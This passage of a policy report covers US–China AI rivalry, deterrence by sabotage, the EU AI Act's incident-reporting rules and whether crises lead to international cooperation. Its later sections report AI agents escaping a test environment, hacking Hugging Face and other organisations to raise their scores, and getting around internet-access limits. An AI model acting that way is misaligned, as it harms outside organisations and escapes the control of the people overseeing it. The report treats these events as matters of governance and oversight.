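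The history of China's nuclear program is somewhat reassuring. In 1963 and 1964, American officials seriously considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about cooperating. The Soviets were not interested, President Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. The United States chose to accept a nuclear-armed China despite its own enormous military advantage. A government that expected AGI to bring permanent domination might decide differently.

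Mueller describes three types of strategy for averting such an attack. A state can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival something, such as transparency or shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it, or even whether a failed training run was caused by sabotage or an ordinary bug. Hiding facilities protects them but brings back the secrecy that frightened the rival.

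### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

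A state that built superintelligence could dominate all others, and if its developers lost control of the project, its rivals might suffer too. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they could. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training, go on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A state that expects this should not try to build superintelligence. The three call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and present it partly as a description of the great powers' current situation.

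To keep deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other in advance which steps would follow which provocations. It also recommends that developers build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and that states be open enough about their projects that nobody attacks a harmless one. Its proposal to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists resembles existing export controls.

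Deterrence by threat of sabotage depends on several things going right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival notices the project in time, a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage works, and a 50 per cent chance that its leaders are willing to order it. The project then has a 21 per cent chance of being stopped. If success is worth 100 to the state behind it and not trying is worth 0, the threat deters only if being stopped would mean a loss of more than about 376. If all three chances were 90 per cent, the project would have a 73 per cent chance of being stopped, and a loss of about 37 would be enough.

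Critics doubt the chances are nearly that good. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the proposal appeared. The table lists the main conditions, the objections to each, and the answers defenders can give.

| Condition | Objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can see the project | The decisive advance may be an algorithm that no satellite can photograph | Large projects employ thousands of people, use a great deal of power and leak |
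| Both sides know the red line | AI takes over research gradually, so no single day marks a bid for dominance | Deterrence has worked with vague lines, and fully automated AI research is a fairly clear one |
| Sabotage works | A developer can restore saved copies of a model and move to another site | Delay may be enough, and repeated attacks add up |
| The threat is believable | Leaders may not risk war with a nuclear power over a research project | They can begin with deniable cyberattacks |
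| Restraint brings safety | A state that has sabotaged one project may attack a civilian one next | Openness about civilian projects reduces mistakes |

The answer about gradual attacks is the strongest, since a government that would never bomb a data centre might well spoil a training run. But such attacks also weaken the deterrent, because the victim can't learn from a deniable attack what it did wrong or what would make the attacks stop, and may just improve its security and carry on.

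The comparison with mutual assured destruction fails on a more basic point, because MAIM requires each side to give up progress in a technology it wants for its economy and to judge every day whether the other has gone too far. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to refrain from launching an attack, which is a single, visible act, and the weapons can sit unused for decades. Under MAIM, the saboteur also has to act before the harm occurs, using intelligence that may be wrong. The threat of sabotage could make racing less attractive in the assurance game described earlier, but a false alarm could start the conflict that the threat is supposed to prevent.

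Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to critics that deterrence is still the best option available. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects deterrence, because sabotage will remain possible whether or not strategists build a doctrine around it. But that possibility is a better reason to agree on limits to sabotage and keep crisis lines open than to rely on the threat of it.

### The case for speed and for controls

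Sarah Kreps argues for faster development on the grounds that it would shorten the ambiguous period before AGI. Her argument relies on Jervis's account of uncertainty. She compares that period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would see a blockade or a round of sanctions, and to warn leaders of consequences they had missed. Rivals could agree on common assumptions and formats for these simulations without sharing their systems, so that their forecasts would differ less. She accepts that models make errors that can accumulate over a chain of decisions, and recommends that militaries test them early and agree on what to do when one fails.

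Her argument depends on a moderate amount of openness. Governments and competitors must be able to see test results and the scale of training, partly by tracking computing power and data centres' electricity use. In 2026 openness has instead declined, with restricted access, altered answers and accusations of theft. Speed without openness would make the uncertain period shorter but more frightening. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted in the same volume that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten, and there is little time to agree on common simulations.

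Defenders of export controls argue nearly the opposite, that slowing a rival gives the leader time. In the race models described earlier, a competitor with a larger lead can take more safety precautions and still win. But if American laboratories use every month gained to train the next model sooner, the controls make the United States more likely to come first without making anyone safer. The November rule does not require the laboratories to use the time differently.

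Controls can also serve as bargaining power, and the 2025 talks offer some support for this. Washington could offer a concession in November because it had issued the Affiliates Rule in September, and China suspended its rare-earth controls in the same round of talks. But China had introduced those controls ten days after the American rule, so Washington may only have undone a response it had provoked. A control is also of little use in negotiations if the other side thinks it is permanent. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That at least suggests the controls are negotiable, though the offer will become less attractive as Chinese chipmakers improve.

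## What Europe can do between two larger AI powers

European governments have some leverage over both the American and Chinese AI industries, though they have no say in which American chips China may buy. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. American and Chinese developers both want European customers, and the European Union can enforce its AI Act against them. This leverage is limited because Europe depends on foreign developers for the models it wants to control.

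### Chip machines and market access

The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which factories need to make Nvidia's best chips. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China since 2019, and later restricted sales of some older models too.

Control over ASML's exports looks like Europe's strongest lever, but the Dutch government grants the licences, not the EU institutions. The machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over ASML too, and the Dutch restrictions have largely followed American requests. A threat to halt deliveries to Taiwan would endanger Europe's own chip supply. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends a modest start in which the EU maps who depends on whom in the chip industry, invests in selected areas and coordinates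 the use of any leverage it finds.

Brussels controls access to its market more directly. If a developer breaks the AI Act, the EU can fine it or cut it off from a market of about 450 million people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The threat works when the developer needs European customers more than they need its model. A ban would also hurt those customers, such as a bank that uses an American model to find flaws in its software. Washington can also withdraw a model before Brussels acts, as its June order to Anthropic showed.

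### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, that threshold captured all the frontier models of its time. The figure in the South Korean, Chinese and American texts is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

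Providers above the threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

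These duties are broad, so the Commission had experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that turns them into procedures. Signing is voluntary. AI Frontiers says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", but under Article 55 that presumption comes only with official European standards, though providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Signing still gives a company a fairly predictable way to satisfy the AI Office, while a company that refuses has to find another way to persuade it.

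Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. Its powers include ordering a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, asking it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a hypothetical turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an investigator must first establish which version of a model was involved.

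The 2026 Digital Omnibus, the first major amendment to the Act, left these frontier rules on schedule. It mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. CERRE reads the amendment as a sign that the EU now gives more weight to innovation relative to preventing harm.

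The delay indirectly affects incident reporting. Article 73 of the Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes as an early warning for authorities. Until the high-risk rules apply, that duty has little effect, and Brussels depends on reports from the developers of the underlying models.

### What Brussels has used so far

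The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in June that the AI Office had mainly relied on informal "compliance dialogues" and would use formal powers where these failed. The Office first used its formal powers within a month of getting them, by sending requests for information.

The AI Office sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to Monday 24 August, which seems likelier because 29 August was a Saturday. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model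 itself.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. "Investigating" may be too strong. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which summarises the same report, explains that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and demanded more information. These demands cover the same subjects as the August safety questions, so they may have been made in the same letters. The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

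The EU has had more trouble getting access to models. As of May, the European Commission had met four or five times with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, while Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered access to its cybersecurity model without being asked. The offer came a month after the Commission had said ChatGPT should face the EU's rules for large search engines, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*, so the company had reason to be helpful.

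The EU eventually tested Mythos, but American export-control orders delayed the testing for months, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* also puts the AI Office's staff at around 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, thinks that is far too few. The new powers to demand access should help when a company is reluctant, but they can't compel the American government to let a model leave the country.

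### From an American laboratory to Brussels

Suppose the runaway agents that broke into Chinese hospitals in the earlier example also break into a Belgian hospital group's network. Engineers at the American developer find the breach at noon on Saturday. The company's lawyers have to decide whether the AI Act applies, whether the incident counts as serious and how soon they must report it.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt whether it covers an agent that escapes from a laboratory exercise. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. No court has settled the question, and four members of the Parliament, including Benifei, think the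 testing exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

A developer would have a better argument for not reporting an incident if its escaped agents ran only on an unreleased model. In the Hugging Face attack, one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released (Faegre Drinker, 2026). This may be one reason why Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but thinks future ones may not be.

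The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If a patient dies because doctors couldn't see an allergy warning, the incident clearly qualifies. A hospital that loses its patient records for a weekend and then restores them has suffered a disruption, but perhaps not an irreversible one. Near misses are the most useful warnings because they come before anyone is hurt, but they fit the definition worst.

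The ambiguity has already had consequences. OpenAI did not formally report an incident called "RubyGems" to the AI Office, although the two were in contact about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules but acknowledges that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

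**Timing.** "Without undue delay" gives no number of days. The Code does, counting from the moment a signatory learns that its model was involved.

| Kind of incident under the Code | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
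| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code lists cyberattacks, so a signatory would probably have to report the Belgian case to Brussels by Thursday noon, even if no patient was harmed. The first report would identify the model, the harm and the company's response. Later reports would explain how the agents got out and what the company has changed. Chinese analysts would want these details to tell an accident from an attack, but information that arrived on Thursday would be several days too late.

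Another EU law, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, could get some of this information to the authorities sooner. It requires a large hospital to send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The Belgian authorities could therefore know by Sunday that something is wrong, though not that an American AI system is responsible. Somebody would have to connect the problems at the hospital with the developer's explanation.

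Companies can also report faster than the Code requires. After the July incidents, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI did not trace the attack of 11–13 July to its own agents until 20 July, according to its technical report, so a deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident could not have warned anyone during the attack.

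The AI Act does not require the EU to warn the United States or China about AI incidents. Article 78, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have such an agreement with the EU covering AI incidents.

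The wording fits the American system badly because CAISI is not a regulator. European governments would also hesitate to give China's Cyberspace Administration details of an American company's security failure. This matters less to the US government, which the developer can contact directly, but it could cut the Chinese government off from the only other official source of information about the incident.

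Brussels could still warn that agents were exploiting a certain flaw and explain how to block them, without revealing trade secrets such as the workings of the company's model, or naming the company. Under the same article, the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights to disseminate warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. Such a warning would protect Chinese hospitals, though Beijing would learn little from it about who was behind the attack.

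### Whether European rules travel

EU officials hoped that the AI Act would spread abroad by itself. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect, which is also the title of her 2020 book. Companies that want to sell in Europe must follow its rules, and if running two versions of a product costs too much, they follow those rules everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Once the companies have paid to comply, they may lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on their competitors, which can produce a de jure effect. The GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, is the usual example of both.

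Bradford sets out conditions for the effect. Frontier AI meets some of them much better than others.

| Bradford's condition | How far frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Well, though Washington can stop a developer from serving it |
| Capacity to enforce | Poorly so far, with a small staff and slow access to models |
| Strict rules | Fairly well for frontier models; the Omnibus postponed others |
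| Customers or products that cannot move away | Partly; customers stay in Europe, but training and testing happen elsewhere |
| One product for all markets | Well for tests before release, poorly for features that firms can switch off by country |

Safety rules are especially likely to meet the condition that a developer sells a single product in all markets. A developer can easily hide a button from European users, but it trains a model once and gains little by testing it for weapons knowledge only for the European market. If a European rule makes the developer find and fix a dangerous ability before release, users in the United States and China benefit too.

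Chatham House, the British think tank, finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It says that countries that might have copied the EU have instead moved away from hard regulation, or turned to other regional bodies or to deals with the United States or China. Critics also tell European policymakers that they are regulating an industry in which Europe has little at stake. Chatham House adds that the Code is open to political pressure because it is contested and non-binding.

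The signatures on the Code are the best evidence on the other side. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers incidents, and Meta refused to sign. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that presents the document as a future global standard, says nearly all the companies that matter have signed. That is roughly right for American developers, but neither source names a Chinese signatory.

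A signature is also weak evidence of Brussels's influence if the company already did what the Code describes, and several signatories had published their own safety policies before the Code existed. The early calls OpenAI and Anthropic made to Brussels are better evidence, since companies seldom volunteer embarrassing news to a foreign regulator that has no power over them.

Some countries and American states have adopted similar rules. In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and California and New York have since passed their own laws. But both states were already debating AI safety, and CERRE traces their laws to the Biden administration's approach. Chatham House is therefore right about governments, but the Code seems to have had a modest de facto effect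 on American developers, who could drop it if the White House told them to.

### Strategies for a third power

CERRE advises the EU to form a "countermodel" with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, rather than try to build a "digital empire" on the American or Chinese model. The EU lacks the software industry and funding to build such an empire, and it has no central authority that could direct the effort. The partners would combine moderate regulation with competition law to keep a handful of firms from dominating AI. CERRE thinks the EU now holds the pivotal position that the US held under Biden, when American policy stood between the Chinese and European approaches.

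The plan could complicate crisis management. CERRE itself concedes that many dispersed companies are harder for a state to monitor than a few large ones. An AI Office that struggles to follow a few developers would have to follow many more. The middle powers may also be unwilling partners because they prefer soft rules and, according to Chatham House, care more about access to frontier technology than about regulating it.

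CFG's researchers rated more than forty policies for urgency, difficulty and political prospects, and kept the twenty that held up best across five scenarios. They want Europe to promote the Code as a worldwide baseline, work with "bridge powers" including India and South Korea, and build a jointly run research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

CFG also proposes that Europe act as a broker by providing verification technology. Europe would develop ways to track chips, run secure computations and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other's inspection tools, but both could rely on equipment that neither had built. Europe would need its own engineers and data centres, however, and it hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. CFG warns that governments can't pick single items from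 its list of proposals, yet the list begins with a unified capital market, which CFG rates as politically difficult and Europeans have discussed for years.

**Closer alignment with the United States** would cost less and might bring quicker results. Britain's experience is a rough test of this approach. Its government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment and staying close to American policy, according to Chatham House. British testers saw Mythos before anyone in Brussels did, though their technical skill probably helped too. By aligning, Europe could give up its rules in exchange for access that Washington can withdraw.

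**Mediation** would rely on Europe's political distance from Washington. Franklin (2026) argues that Trump's quarrels with his allies, including over Greenland, make Europeans more credible in Beijing, which used to regard them as an extension of American power. Middle powers could agree with China on early signs of danger and on how to respond to incidents, and a later US administration might join. In the meantime, the middle powers would make access to their markets conditional on binding safety rules.

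Franklin wrote in February, when Washington and Beijing had held no official AI talks since Geneva. The two governments now talk directly and don't need a mediator for ordinary business. One would become useful if those talks stopped, for example after the trade truce expires. It is unclear whether China would accept a European mediator, since the Netherlands still bars ASML from selling it the company's most advanced machines.

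These strategies are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Europe can build test facilities with Canada and Japan, keep enforcing the AI Act and offer its services as a broker at the same time. It would be much harder for Europe to align with the United States while enforcing its rules against American companies. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules in July, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", Soares reports. A large fine on an American AI developer would bring a similar reaction.

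### Outside the US–China channel

The EU once had regular channels for discussing AI with both powers. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council worked on common approaches to AI risk but last met in April 2024, and AI was on the agenda of an EU–China digital dialogue in September 2023. In 2026 the clearest exchanges on frontier AI have been with American companies. In the autumn Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed talks with the main laboratories on pacing the technology's development, but AFP doubted that they could achieve much without the American government. On the Chinese side, Franklin points to visits by European leaders early in the year, after which the Communist Party's newspaper praised a "pragmatic turn" and mentioned digital governance as a shared interest, though this is far from an agreement to report incidents.

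Because Europe is outside the US–China channel, it may be the last to learn of an incident. In the hospital example, Washington could warn Beijing on Saturday night while Brussels waits until Thursday for the developer's report, even though the same agents are inside a Belgian network. The two governments may also agree on what counts as an incident without consulting Europe, which would give companies a second definition to follow.

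The channel also loses the EU's legal definition of an AI incident, which has faults, but neither government has published one of its own. It loses the reports companies file in Europe too, which have some value as evidence because companies file them under threat of a fine. In the earlier example, 80 warnings were honest for every 30 that hid an attack, so Beijing put the chance that a given warning hid an attack at 27 per cent.

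Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer's report to Brussels matches the American warning in 60 of the 80 honest cases but in only 5 of the 30 false ones. A matching report would cut Beijing's suspicion from 27 to about 8 per cent, because 5 of 65 such warnings would be false. Without a match, suspicion would rise to 56 per cent. The check works only if European reports arrive within hours and Brussels is allowed to confirm their content, and neither condition is met at present.

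Washington is reluctant to admit a third member and has warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Admitting the EU, with its 27 member states, would also create many more places where secrets could leak. All three might accept a smaller arrangement. Each government that sends a warning through the channel would also send it to any other country whose networks the AI system has entered, and the EU's AI Office would keep an engineer on call to respond.

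## Whether a serious AI incident leads to cooperation

Neither Washington nor Beijing currently has much reason to let a third party share its warnings about AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a disaster could quickly change such calculations. Chatham House published the study in March 2026, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer, so the rest of the year offers a partial test of the argument.

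### How a crisis could break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules on frontier AI are nearly impossible under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes and gains little by binding them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Better-designed summits would not change either position.

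They expect more from a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem and briefly makes policy change easier. In ordinary times, the few companies that would bear the cost of a safety rule fight it hard, while everyone else would gain only a little from it. Any one of several ministries or committees can also block it. After a disaster, leaders have to decide within days, and anyone who blocks action risks taking the blame. The opportunity ends when attention drifts, opponents regroup or another crisis begins.

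According to the study, what governments achieve in that time depends on four factors. The first is framing, or how people understand the event. If a bank's trading program fails, for example, the public may see one firm's mistake or a danger to every bank. The second is legitimate authority, which means that somebody can decide without the usual consents and that others accept the decision. The third is existing institutional pathways, such as laws, forums and emergency procedures, which governments rarely manage to create during a crisis. The fourth is incentives aligned well enough that governments and companies still want the reform after the emergency.

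Wilkinson and colleagues are not entirely consistent about these factors, since they also require, when they sum up their cases, that the harm fall equally on all major powers and that its cause be clear. The two lists are compatible, because equal harm helps to align incentives and a clear cause helps with framing. But a theory with this many conditions is hard to refute, because nearly every failed reform will lack at least one of them.

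### Four earlier crises

The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits the argument best. Losses on American mortgages spread through the credit system, wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and brought down banks in several countries at once. Economists understood how one bank's failure frightens other banks' lenders, so governments could agree on what was going wrong. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and used them to lend, guarantee deposits and rescue banks.

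Governments then strengthened existing international bodies. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and the Financial Stability Forum became the Financial Stability Board. Bank supervisors wrote Basel III, a set of rules requiring banks to hold more capital, and the United States, China and the EU all follow it. Under a related scheme, a bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement, so regulators don't have to argue for these measures bank by bank. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

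Chernobyl led to binding treaties even during the Cold War. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish technicians detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They had the agency as a place to negotiate, and they could start from the voluntary guidelines it had published on both subjects shortly before the accident. The notification convention obliges governments to report reactor accidents that could affect other countries, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remains voluntary.

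WannaCry had smaller results. In May 2017 this program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locked their files and demanded payment. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Estimates put the worldwide damage at about $8 billion. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread by buying a web address. Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber crises and adding cyber risks to its emergency planning.

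Wilkinson and colleagues also say WannaCry clarified that states should not attack hospitals. That claim is weaker, because UN experts had already agreed on norms for critical infrastructure by 2015. In June 2017, a month after the attack, the next UN group of experts failed to agree on a report, and another destructive program, NotPetya, exploited the same software flaw. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but the attackers had used a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, which was awkward for Washington too.

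COVID-19 did far more harm. Officially, it killed over 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Yet governments quarrelled over the virus's origin, competed for vaccines and chose their own policies, from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's strict quarantines. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make anyone follow its advice. In 2025 its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that contains no firm duties to share vaccines or pay for preparation.

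The table applies the four factors to these cases. The grades are approximate.

| Crisis | Shared framing | Accepted authority | Existing pathway | Aligned incentives | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, once the facts were out | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, with draft text | Mostly | Two conventions in five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Yes, central banks and finance ministries | Yes, several forums | Yes, among large economies | Financial Stability Board, Basel III |
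| WannaCry, 2017 | In Britain | In Britain | In Britain | Partly | Very little |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | No | Disputed | Weak | No | A late agreement with weak duties |

### How often crises lead to agreement

Studying only crises that led to reform can't show how often crises lead to reform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 serious crises have all four factors and that 10 of those 40 end in a strong agreement. Someone who studies only those ten will find the four factors every time and miss the 30 crises that had the same factors but produced no strong agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by including COVID-19 and naming climate change as another failure. But they chose a few famous crises for variety, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often crises lead to reform.

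It is more informative to follow one technology through its best-known accidents, including those that changed little.

| Nuclear accident | International rules that followed |
|---|---|
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | None; Moscow kept it secret |
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | None |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Voluntary IAEA guidelines in the mid-1980s |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Two binding conventions that year and a third in 1994 |
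| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | A non-binding declaration in 2015, after a proposed treaty amendment failed |

Of the five accidents, only Chernobyl led to new treaties. The sample is too small and varied to calculate odds for AI, but Fukushima is a useful comparison because it received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA was stronger by then, and nobody seriously disputed that an earthquake and tsunami had caused the accident. Even so, no new treaty followed, because governments with older reactors did not want one that might make them pay for rebuilding.

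Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and they call their own approach second-best. They argue that preparation largely decides the result. Chernobyl supports this view, because the IAEA already had guidelines to build on. COVID-19 is harder to explain this way. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then suffered badly. Preparation did not help much when leaders distrusted the experts or would not use the plans.

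AI incidents may also lack some features that made agreement easier in 1986 and 2008. An AI system could harm one country and leave its rival unharmed or better off. Investigators may disagree for months about whether a system malfunctioned or followed someone's instructions. In the hospital example, Beijing had to decide over a weekend whether runaway American agents were an accident or an attack, and the two sides might have retaliated before anyone settled the question. The same event can also strengthen cooperation among some states and lead them to use force against another. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention for the cooperation on security and financial monitoring that followed, also led to a war in Afghanistan within a month.

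### The incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage than any of these crises. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, while looking for information that would improve their scores. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said no customer data was compromised. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

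Other cases came to light over the following weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* says OpenAI's agents invaded several US government pages as well as the Australian portal. "Invaded" may be too strong for the American sites, which the Associated Press said the agents had "probed".

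The companies reacted first. OpenAI suspended part of its testing in July and announced in August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises. In late September, after another agent had got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

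On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company could arrange coordination across the industry or cooperation between governments alone.

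The US government blamed the companies and declined to regulate them. Bessent said OpenAI's managers, "not a bunch of agents", were responsible for the July attack, according to Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). He agreed that companies whose agents break out should face legal consequences, but told the laboratories they could slow down whenever they wanted. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the laboratories to take responsibility for their risks. Trump called the warnings of danger to humanity a "hoax" and rejected new federal rules in favour of self-regulation and the White House Accord, according to Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*.

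### Did the incidents produce the channel?

The United States proposed the incident channel on 20 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but Bessent's public explanations don't establish that the attack led to the proposal. After the talks that day, he spoke of common goals and common threats (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He gave equally general reasons in his November speech (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). He doesn't attribute the proposal to OpenAI's accidents in either account.

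Bessent did name an incident in an interview in early October, but it involved a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi, which had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, quotes him as saying that this had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". His statement is the most direct evidence that an incident influenced the talks, but it is an American negotiator's opinion about what Chinese leaders were thinking.

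The accidents with runaway agents probably helped shape the agenda. Before the September talks, according to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported that American officials intended to raise the misuse of AI agents and ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. Bessent later confirmed that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents. But RAND had recommended incident reporting in 2025, and the two governments were already discussing safeguards in May 2026 because of what Anthropic's Mythos could do. OpenAI announced the intrusions into US government sites only around the time Trump and Xi met, after Bessent had made his proposal, though officials may have known earlier.

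Bessent's remark about Kimi also suggests why an incident may not encourage restraint. An incident can convince a government that AI is dangerous, that it is powerful, or both. In the worked example of two rival states, a government that puts its expected loss from each racer (pL) at 0.5 races whatever its rival does. If a frightening incident raises that estimate to 1.2, the game becomes an assurance game for that government, and it will hold back if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will too. But if the same incident also persuades it that winning alone is worth 4.5 instead of 4, racing against a rival that holds back brings 4.5 − 1.2, or 3.3. That is more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so the government races even though it is more afraid than before.

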